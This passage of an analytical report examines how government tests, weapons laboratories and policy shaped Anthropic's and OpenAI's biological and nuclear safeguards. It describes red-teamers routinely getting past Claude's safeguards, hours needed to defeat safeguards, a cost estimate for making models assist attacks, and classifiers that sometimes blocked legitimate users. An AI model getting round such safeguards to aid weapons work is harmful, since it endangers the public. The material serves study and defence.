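The US institute began as the AI Safety Institute, within NIST. It announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In October it asked the public how developers could build and release chemical and biological AI models responsibly. The institute thus gave biology separate attention, but its request was about specialised scientific tools more than chatbots. Like the executive order's lower computing threshold, the request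 was aimed largely at laboratories other than the frontier developers.

Later that month, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which divided the testing of AI models among government agencies. The institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, AI autonomy and other risks as appropriate. Other agencies would add classified tests.

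| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | Deadline for classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | US AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency | Ability to test within 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy | Department of Energy | Ability to test within 120 days |
| Chemical and biological weapons | US AI Safety Institute | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to plan | Plan within 210 days, pilot project within 270 |
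| Autonomous systems | US AI Safety Institute | No agency named | None |

The memorandum gave the institute 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would measure whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the building of other models with these abilities. The institute would share the results with the developer, along with any suitable remedies. It would also be the government's main contact with a developer whenever an agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, though all of these duties depended on the companies' cooperation.

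Biology came last in the schedule for classified tests. The National Security Agency already dealt with cyberattacks and the Department of Energy with nuclear weapons, but no single agency was responsible for biological weapons. Biological tests were also sensitive because a treaty bans work on offensive biological weapons, and the planners had to make sure that nobody mistook the tests for such work. This counts somewhat against the idea that biology took priority because it was the easiest danger for officials to check. If that were the reason, nuclear weapons should have ranked higher, because the agency responsible for them had experience, its own laboratories and an earlier deadline. Yet OpenAI's framework, as noted, ranks them below biological weapons.

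The memorandum also came too late to explain the institute's choice of subjects. Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, two days before Biden signed, and by then the British and American institutes had tested the model's abilities in biology, cyber and AI development.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, and then OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December. They ran separate but complementary tests and gave each company the results before release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes four methods: testers asked the model questions with known answers, set it multi-step tasks with software tools, had scientists watch it work, and had machine-learning experts try to get past its safeguards. The Claude tests covered biology, cyber, software and AI development,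 and the strength of safeguards. The institutes published o1 results in all of these areas except safeguards.

The testers gave the same tasks to earlier models from both companies to judge whether each new model was an improvement. The table shows the main published scores for each new model beside those of the best earlier model.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best earlier model | o1 | Best earlier model |
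|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The comparisons are rough. Small differences may be within the margin of error, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* noted that the version of o1 tested had trouble using tools, which may have lowered its scores.

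The British institute withheld its biology results, so only the American institute's were published. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, Claude did about as well as earlier models and usually significantly worse than human experts. When the testers gave it software for analysing biological data, it improved and sometimes outperformed the experts. The same software helped o1, especially on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but o1 otherwise did about as well as its predecessors.

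Readers of these summaries would have seen little reason for a company to strengthen its biological safeguards that winter. The British institute had more worrying evidence. It disclosed a year later that models had first beaten people with doctorates on its open-ended biology questions in early 2024, months before either joint test. The two sets of questions differed, so both findings can be right. But Anthropic and OpenAI received the institutes' findings before release, while outsiders saw only the American institute's. Someone judging the companies' motives from public evidence in 2024 would therefore have underestimated their reasons for concern.

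Both institutes reported getting past Claude's built-in safeguards, the American testers in most cases and the British testers routinely. Neither institute broke its results down by type of danger, so they do not show whether biology was already better protected than other subjects in 2024.

The joint tests left out several dangers. The summaries contain no results on chemical weapons, although the memorandum listed them, or on nuclear and radiological weapons, which were the Department of Energy's responsibility. They also contain nothing on persuasion, disinformation, privacy or bias, all of which were in the British institute's founding remit. The tests of AI development were indirectly relevant to loss of control, but the institutes reported no test of whether a model would deceive the people overseeing it.

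Biology had no special status among the subjects tested. NIST's account of the o1 test put cyber first, and both subjects had outside experts. Those for cyber came from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and those for biology came from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

### "Demonstrable risks"

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests, but would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its new tasks included comparing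 American models with those of adversaries and looking for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models.

Those three risks are the first three in Biden's memorandum, in the same order. The fourth, the autonomy of AI systems, was dropped, as was the memorandum's provision for tests of privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. Biology therefore remained on the list despite a change of president and a deliberate attempt to remove its predecessor's politics from the institute.

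The word "demonstrable" is some of the clearest evidence that officials prefer dangers they can recognise. A tester can show a minister that a model answers a question about a pathogen, but would struggle to show that a model might one day escape its developers' control. However, the word fits cyber better than biology, because a tester can watch a model break into a practice network, whereas the case for biological danger rests on test scores and expert judgement about what an attacker could do with the answers. If the administration had cared only about what it could demonstrate, it might well have named only cyber.

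In May 2026, CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the administration's priorities. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure what a model could do for someone who had bypassed those safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across government can take part. These experts give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group of specialists convened by CAISI.

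The group gives weapons and security agencies a regular way to influence what CAISI tests. But NIST's announcement did not rank the dangers or specify how many of the 40 evaluations involved biology, so the count does not show how much attention biology received.

The two institutes also differ greatly in funding. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British government has committed £360 million to AISI, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure is not for a single year, but the gap is still large, and it may be one reason why the best-documented repair to a biological safeguard came from work with the British institute.

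### How a test becomes an investment

A government test can cost a developer money well before it finds anything, because the company has to give the testers access. Ordinary customer accounts are enough for simple questions, but a serious test of safeguards may need special versions of the model and engineers to support them. The testers then report weaknesses, and the company decides which to fix. Afterwards, it can describe the work in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to explain its testing. Citing a government tester there gives the company some credibility, and a company that has done so once may find it awkward to stop.

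OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes all of these stages. In May 2025 AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for the GPT-5 model and for ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users on its own virtual computer. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week until August.

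AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering and configuration, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained some of its classifiers further. It also kept a set of AISI's successful attacks to measure later improvements. AISI judged that the full system was substantially stronger by the end. OpenAI referred readers to the system cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for more on its testing.

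This is good evidence that a government test changed a biological safeguard, but weaker evidence that the government made OpenAI care about biological misuse. OpenAI's own policy defined the misuse that AISI tested for, and the company had already made what it called large-scale investments in protection against it. OpenAI also ran three other testing campaigns on its biological safeguards, which took more than 5,000 hours in total. AISI improved a system that OpenAI was building anyway. OpenAI did not publish the cost of the repairs or an estimate of how many weaknesses it would have found without help.

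Anthropic gave a similar account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, writing that both institutes had examined several versions of its protections and that their findings had helped improve them. CyberScoop reported that the institutes had access to Anthropic's classifiers and to its models at different stages of development. In its review of 2025, the AI Security Institute counted dozens of weaknesses found through its biosecurity work with the two companies. All three organisations have an interest in describing the arrangement as a success, but OpenAI's list of repairs is specific enough to be more than publicity.

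The best-documented repair from CAISI's testing in the same period was in cybersecurity. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI therefore responded to government testers on cybersecurity as well as biology, at least when they found a conventional flaw that could be fixed quickly. Keeping a model from helping with cyberattacks is harder and takes more sustained work, which makes it more like the work on biology.

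### Did testing put biology ahead?

By December 2025, safeguards against biological misuse were often much harder to defeat than other safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute. The institute measures a safeguard by how long its experts need to defeat it reliably. For one model, they needed 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for a type of misuse outside biology. These are the institute's latest published figures of this kind, but they cover only one model and are not an industry average.

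Biological safeguards had also improved quickly. In the institute's comparison of two leading models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get past these safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. But protection varied by developer, with one recent model's biological safeguards holding for 30 minutes and another developer's for more than ten times as long. The institute eventually got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

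The institutes' choice of subjects cannot explain why developers' biological safeguards were stronger than their cyber safeguards, because both governments had grouped the two subjects together since 2023. If developers had built safeguards for whatever officials tested, cyber safeguards should have been about as strong as biological ones. Anthropic and OpenAI had also begun testing for biological misuse before either institute existed.

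The institutes' work after they chose their subjects may have widened the gap. AISI tested models' abilities in several fields, but its documented months of work with OpenAI on misuse safeguards were about biology. A safeguard that experts attack every week, and engineers repair after each attack, should take longer to defeat than one that receives less attention, so some of the 5 hours may be due to AISI's own earlier work. But that work started from OpenAI's existing investment and policy, so testing more likely widened an existing lead than created one.

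The institute itself gave two explanations. Developers build some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, for a single type of misuse, so protection against other types is weaker. And a subject with few harmless uses is easier to guard without turning away legitimate customers. The second explanation suggests a commercial motive that has little to do with officials or the size of the danger. Programmers are among the developers' most important customers, and many of their ordinary questions resemble an attacker's, whereas few customers need help with dangerous pathogens. A developer could consider cyberattacks and biological weapons equally serious and still guard more heavily against biological weapons because doing so loses it less business.

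Differences between companies' safeguards are also hard to attribute to testing. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, estimated what it would cost an attacker to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with the US institute for almost two years, while xAI and Google had signed their agreements less than three months before. We would expect this pattern if government testing strengthened safeguards, but also if the companies that already took misuse most seriously were the first to invite the testers in.

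## Joint work with weapons laboratories and biodefence agencies

Safety institutes test for many dangers and leave developers to fix any problems. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have also worked with agencies that specialise in weapons or disease. These agencies know things about their subjects that companies don't, so they are well placed to tell developers what to guard against. Of all official requests, theirs should be the most likely to lead to safeguards.

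Much of this joint work is biodefence, such as detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines. Biodefence helps a country withstand an attack, but it does not stop a model from helping the attacker. The stated value of the companies' contributions can also overstate what they spend, because they often contribute credits to use their models. Credits worth £100 million at list price probably cost a developer much less than that in cash.

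### The Los Alamos experiment

Los Alamos National Laboratory designs nuclear weapons for the US Department of Energy and also has a bioscience division. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of whether a chatbot helps people do biological laboratory work. OpenAI (2024) linked the study to Biden's executive order, which had directed the department's laboratories to help evaluate frontier models, including their biological capabilities. The order gave OpenAI a willing partner but did not oblige the company to work with it. OpenAI also presented the study as an extension of its earlier experiment with GPT-4, which had tested only written answers.

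The study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, addressed the objection that planning an attack on paper is much easier than doing the laboratory work. The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of such work. Over about three days, each had to insert a gene into *E. coli* and get the bacteria to produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

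On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with the model and three without it had finished. Chemical analysis then confirmed proinsulin in three samples from the group with the model and two from the group without it.

With groups this small, one unusually careful participant can change the result. Experts also helped people who got stuck. The researchers considered the results consistent with uplift but had too few participants to establish it. The largest public trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), later found no significant difference between novices with and without a model in how many completed a full sequence of laboratory tasks.

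Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research funds. OpenAI provided its models and some technical help, while the laboratory contributed its expertise and designed the experiment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). In their accounts, neither partner says who approached the other first.

It is hard to trace any safeguard to this work. The researchers suggested that models could refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment, although an earlier version of ChatGPT with voice and video had explained this badly, often telling volunteers to press a red button that did not exist. But by June 2025, six months before the paper appeared, OpenAI had decided that its public models should withhold the detail a novice would need to misuse a biological procedure. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities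 in biology* (2025) mentions the Los Alamos study but does not credit it for that policy. The company may have learned something from early results, but it had also consulted many other specialists.

### A classifier for nuclear conversations

Anthropic's partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile, began in April 2024 and produced a safeguard. Anthropic says the purpose was to assess whether Claude could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, and that a private company would struggle to do this alone because the relevant information is so sensitive. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partnership also aimed to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top-secret settings, which made the government a possible customer as well as a holder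 of sensitive information.

NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern building a nuclear weapon rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency had prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company to see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, and the agency checked whether the classifier's labels were right. Because Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, the two sides used artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

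The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, so its only mistakes were harmful prompts it missed. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The misses were therefore 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of harmful ones, which means about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2).

Ordinary traffic is very different from the test, because nuclear conversations are rare and most people who have them presumably mean no harm. The test probably contained only about 80 harmless prompts, so a false-alarm rate of 2% could easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic found false alarms once the classifier was running, when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless.

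The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. In August 2025 it was monitoring some of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to the company's other safeguards. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

### Biodefence and model credits

OpenAI took the initiative in its biodefence work. In June 2025, when it expected its next models to reach its "High" rating for biology, it announced a July summit for government researchers and nonprofit organisations. It wanted to discuss misuse, explore how its models could speed up research, and deepen its partnerships with the US and allied governments. More than 50 government experts came to its San Francisco headquarters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. OpenAI had already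 described its new biological safeguards in the post announcing the summit, so the summit cannot have led to them.

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life sciences research. In May, after briefing the White House and several agencies, it opened the model to selected US and allied government bodies. It also launched Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that gives approved developers free use of the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Fourth Eon Biosecurity among the programme's early partners. Livermore, which also designs nuclear weapons, is studying how AI could help it develop medical treatments, and Fourth Eon screens DNA orders.

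Rosalind is partly a safeguard, because trusted access lets OpenAI keep tighter limits on what the public can use. Better DNA screening could also stop a dangerous order, whichever model the buyer had consulted. But the programme is mainly for defence. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out five lines of action, three of which are medical countermeasures, early warning, and diagnosis and response. It lists safeguards and evaluations as one of its five commitments.

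Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced on 24 October 2026, is even more clearly biodefence. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit that will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the defence ministry's science laboratory and other public bodies. Its first tasks are to detect new threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government justified the lab partly by warning that AI could lower the barriers to harmful activity, yet neither task limits what a model will tell a user. The announcement does not say whether ministers or the companies made the first approach. Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that it also gave no director, site, start date or funding period.

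The lab's headline figure of up to £300 million combines public money and company credits, which the table separates. For comparison, the table also includes what OpenAI promised US researchers in *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) under the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to apply AI to science.

| Contributor and recipient | Form | Stated value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
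| British government to the AI Biosecurity Lab | Public funding | £100 million | Biodefence |
| OpenAI to the AI Biosecurity Lab | Computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models | £100 million | Biodefence |
| Anthropic to the AI Biosecurity Lab | Model credits, access and technical support | Up to £100 million | Biodefence |
| OpenAI to about 2,000 US researchers | Access to its coding tool, Codex | $4 million | General science |
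| OpenAI to two US research campaigns | Model use | $3 million | Superconductors, and a survey of where AI can already advance science |
| OpenAI to US researchers who buy model use | Discount | Up to $10 million of use for $2.5 million | General science |

None of these sums pays directly for a safeguard. The 75% discount in the last row could bring OpenAI customers as well as help science. Stan reports that the British government's package that week also included £120 million for AISI. That money is more likely to strengthen safeguards.

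### Why nuclear weapons did not come first

OpenAI's framework ranks nuclear weapons below biological ones, although the state has more expertise in nuclear weapons and guards nuclear secrets closely. Anthropic made similar choices. It began testing for biological misuse a year before it started working with the NNSA. Its biological classifiers became a substantial running cost, whereas its nuclear classifier began as an experiment on part of its traffic.

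One reason is that a lack of knowledge is less of an obstacle to a nuclear attack than to a biological one. The Los Alamos researchers point out that governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction. Biological agents occur in nature, and people with modest resources can grow them using common equipment. Someone who learned bomb design from a model would still need fissile material, but a model that taught laboratory skills could remove one of the main obstacles to a biological attack. Scientists at a nuclear weapons laboratory therefore have much the same reason as the developers to worry about AI and biology.

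Secrecy also limits what a company can usefully spend. A developer can hire virologists to write test questions, but it can't easily hire weapons designers to do the same, because so much of what they know is classified. Anthropic needed a list that the NNSA could share. The same secrecy presumably reduces the risk too, by keeping many of the most useful details out of the public text that models learn from.

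Nuclear safeguards may also be cheap. If few users ask about nuclear weapons, a classifier has few difficult cases to judge and turns away few paying customers. The smaller investment therefore does not prove that Claude is less well protected against nuclear misuse, but it is evidence against the idea that official interest determines how much developers spend.

Government knowledge most directly affected nuclear safeguards. The NNSA's list became a working classifier within about a year and a half of the partnership's start, while neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has identified a specific safeguard that came from their experiment.

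### Which attackers the safeguards anticipate

Developers' safeguards can also be compared with official fears by type of attacker. OpenAI's "High" threshold, much like Anthropic's, concerns novices with basic relevant training. An opinion article in TIME argued that the field was too focused on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and gave far less attention to states, terrorist groups, chemical weapons and biological agents that do not spread between people. The technical steps differ for each kind of weapon, so tests and filters designed around pandemic viruses may miss other weapons.

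Some researchers who study lone attackers accept part of this criticism. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* examines how an individual or tiny group might engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It calls this one narrow pathway and recommends separate analysis of anthrax and of misuse by states. It also concludes that three technical barriers currently make such attacks very unlikely.

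Governments worry about a wider set of attackers. Nabi writes in *Biodefense Blind Spot* (2026) that the 2022 US National Biodefense Strategy acknowledges state biological weapons programmes in Russia, North Korea, China and Iran. Breaking Defense (2026) described terrorists using AI mostly for propaganda, explosives and planning attacks. Biological attacks have been rare, making up 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years (about one in 5,800) in a database cited in the Center for Security Policy Studies' *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats*.

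That record is a poor guide to a rare catastrophe, especially if AI removes the obstacles that made biological attacks rare. But it is a reason to be careful with official alarm as well as the companies' warnings. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Bergen, 2026) describes a long history of hyped fears about such attacks, including Vice President Dick Cheney's concern after the attacks of September 2001.

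Developers have a reasonable case for aiming their safeguards at beginners rather than states. A government with a weapons programme has its own scientists and can run a freely available model that no American company controls, so a refusal from Claude or ChatGPT would do little to hinder it. Beginners gain the most from a model that teaches well, and a contagious virus could let one of them do harm on a scale otherwise out of reach for an individual.

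This answer is weaker for organised groups, which may include some trained people and can tolerate more failed attempts. It also weakens as models surpass specialists, because even a skilled team would then benefit from them. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models might help highly skilled attackers as well as beginners. Its "High" threshold also covers chemical weapons, so the complaint about chemical weapons is about how much attention they receive in practice.

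Developers do not seem to have worked through a list of the threats that agencies fear. But their usual scenario is close to the one that the interim reporting rule in Biden's executive order singled out, in which non-state actors have biological weapons. We would expect this overlap if specialists such as Casagrande persuaded both sides.

### Military uses of AI

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that national-security directives had encouraged an overwhelming focus on CBRN weapons, which they regarded as a hypothetical use of AI, and that this focus had obscured how armed forces were already using the technology. They were chiefly concerned with intelligence, surveillance and target selection, where mistakes can kill civilians. Commercial models also learn from personal information, which could help an army or its enemies to find people,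 and a filter for questions about pathogens does not prevent this. They suggested it might be necessary to keep military systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

The nuclear partnership gives this criticism some support. According to Axios, the relationship that produced Anthropic's classifier began as a way to bring Claude into top-secret settings. It could therefore make the company look cautious about weapons while preparing its product for use by national-security agencies.

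A defender of the focus on CBRN could reply that an engineered pandemic might kill far more people than a failure in a targeting system, and that waiting for the first attack would be reckless. The biological danger has also become less hypothetical as models have improved. A better reply is that attention to CBRN evidently did not stop Anthropic from noticing other dangers. The company had done as much as any developer on CBRN, yet it refused to let the Pentagon use its products for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

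This answers the claim that CBRN distracts developers, at least in Anthropic's case, but not the criticism of governments. US officials asked developers to stop others from using AI to make weapons, while the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI.

### Did the work earn official favour?

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts show little sign that it rewarded visible work on biology. R&D World lists a $200 million Defense Department pilot among OpenAI's government business, along with deployments at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling. A year later, xAI's safeguards were still among the weaker ones in FAR.AI's comparison. The Pentagon appears to have wanted capable models from several suppliers, and none of the four companies got a larger contract for its biological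 safeguards.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows more clearly how little protection such work could give. After months of failed negotiations over autonomous weapons and surveillance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a national-security risk to the supply chain in March 2026. Anthropic's nuclear classifier and its testing agreement with CAISI did not prevent the designation, which the company says has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026).

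The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down a parallel designation made under a different law. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority about the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

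Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026) predicted in November that the full court would probably rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

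The dispute was not about biology, so it does not show that officials dismiss biological safeguards. Other parts of the government still valued Anthropic's cooperation, and by May 2026, two months after the designation, CAISI had renegotiated its testing agreement with the company. But goodwill at one agency evidently did not carry over to another, and a restriction that one official considers responsible may look to another like a supplier interfering with military operations.

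The blacklisting is weak evidence of why Anthropic first invested in biological safeguards, because a company can seek favour and fail to get it. Anthropic's refusal to drop restrictions that the Pentagon opposed is better evidence. It gave up a contract and risked serious harm to its business, which would be strange if it had built safeguards mainly to please officials. OpenAI's motives are harder to judge. Between July 2025 and July 2026 it hosted government scientists, gave them free or discounted use of its models, and expanded its business with some of the same institutions. Its work on biology may have helped it win that business, but xAI's contract suggests that the Pentagon did not require such work.

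## Safeguards switched on in 2025 while Washington cut biosecurity staff

In 2025 the White House lost most of its biological threat specialists, while Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their strictest biological safeguards yet. If the companies had been acting mainly to satisfy American officials, their safeguards should have lapsed or at least stopped growing that year.

### The cuts in Washington

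By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security. They coordinated the federal agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave scientific advice to senior officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, citing anonymous former officials, that the team shrank quickly after Trump returned to office, and that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. The work passed to a small, changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and an Air Force doctor.

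The White House also removed everyone from its pandemic preparedness office, which it revived in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. It closed the National Security Council's health security unit, and reorganisations broke up biological threat teams at Homeland Security and in the intelligence director's office. A new policy on synthesis screening was due in August 2025 but had not appeared a year later. A White House official said the administration's commitment to biological safety was "clear and ongoing", but did not answer questions about the staff cuts.

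Federal biosecurity spending fell less than staffing did. The Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank in Washington, found that spending peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in the first year of Trump's second term, with further cuts proposed. The government's ability to request information from developers and understand it declined more than spending. After Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, companies no longer had to report their biological tests, and the White House had few people left who could have interpreted the results.

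| 2025 | US government | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | Trump revokes the executive order, and the White House biosecurity team soon starts to shrink | Anthropic publishes research on the classifiers it will switch on in May |
| February to April | Cuts and reorganisations continue | Anthropic decides to prepare stronger safeguards for its next most advanced model, and OpenAI says it is investing more in its own |
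| May | The US AI Safety Institute has tested Claude Opus 4 before its release | Anthropic releases Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards |
| June | The Commerce Department turns the institute into CAISI and keeps biosecurity on its list | OpenAI says it expects its next models to reach its "High" rating for biology |
| July | The AI Action Plan appears | OpenAI treats ChatGPT Agent as "High" |

### A rule that doubt could trigger

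Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Before May 2025, all the company's models ran under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous CBRN requests. Anthropic must move a model up to ASL-3 if the model reaches the framework's CBRN threshold, which concerns help to people with only a basic technical background. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that ASL-3 also applies if the company has not determined that a model is far enough below the threshold.

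On 22 May, Anthropic announced the first use of its ASL-3 protections, for Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The company had not concluded that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but said it could not rule this out. It added that it might remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, stayed under ASL-2 but did better than its predecessors on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company then decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger safeguards, whether or not it had established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready in time and expected to learn from running them.

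Anthropic's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. Staff described forbidden uses, clearly acceptable uses, and acceptable uses close to the forbidden ones, then generated artificial conversations of each kind to train the classifiers. Slower software reviewed conversations afterwards. Outsiders could earn rewards for reporting ways past the classifiers, and vetted customers could get exemptions. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls around its model weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

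Anthropic concentrated on stopping "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards on one question after another, rather than trying to block every dangerous fact. It did so because biosecurity experts had told it that a model would help an attacker mainly through repeated exchanges over a long project. The classifiers required what Anthropic called a moderate amount of extra computing, and they sometimes blocked legitimate users.

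### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI had been warning of a similar threshold since February. It said then that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. In April OpenAI said it expected to cross the threshold soon and was intensifying its investment in safeguards.

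Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will not release a model rated "High" for its potential to help novices until it is confident it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A group of senior staff assesses the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who can delay a release, limit who may use the model or turn off some of its features. A committee of the board oversees their decisions.

By June, before it had rated any model "High", OpenAI had put early versions of some of the safeguards on several models, including o3. Monitors covered every product that used its frontier models and blocked answers that looked unsafe. A blocked answer also triggered an automated review, and sometimes a human one. OpenAI could suspend the user's account and, in egregious cases, notify the police.

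Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted without proof that its model had crossed the relevant threshold. When it treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in July, it called the step precautionary, according to CSIS. It had already acknowledged that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and could not definitively predict real misuse.

### What Anthropic knew in May 2025

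The most direct evidence came from planning trials. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists from Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, compared with 42% for people using Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for those using Opus 4. Every participant still made at least one critical error.

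In the system card for the two models, Anthropic published the thresholds it had set for several tests. The table compares these thresholds with Opus 4's results.

| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.53 times the internet-only score | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant added risk from 5 times | Acceptable, but close |
| First long virology task | 0.83 | Safe below 0.50, concerning above 0.80 | Concerning |
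| Second long virology task | 0.72 | Same as for the first task | In between |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Above the expert average | Expert average of 22.1% | Over the line |
| Questions on biological weapons | Beat experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 | Well below the line |
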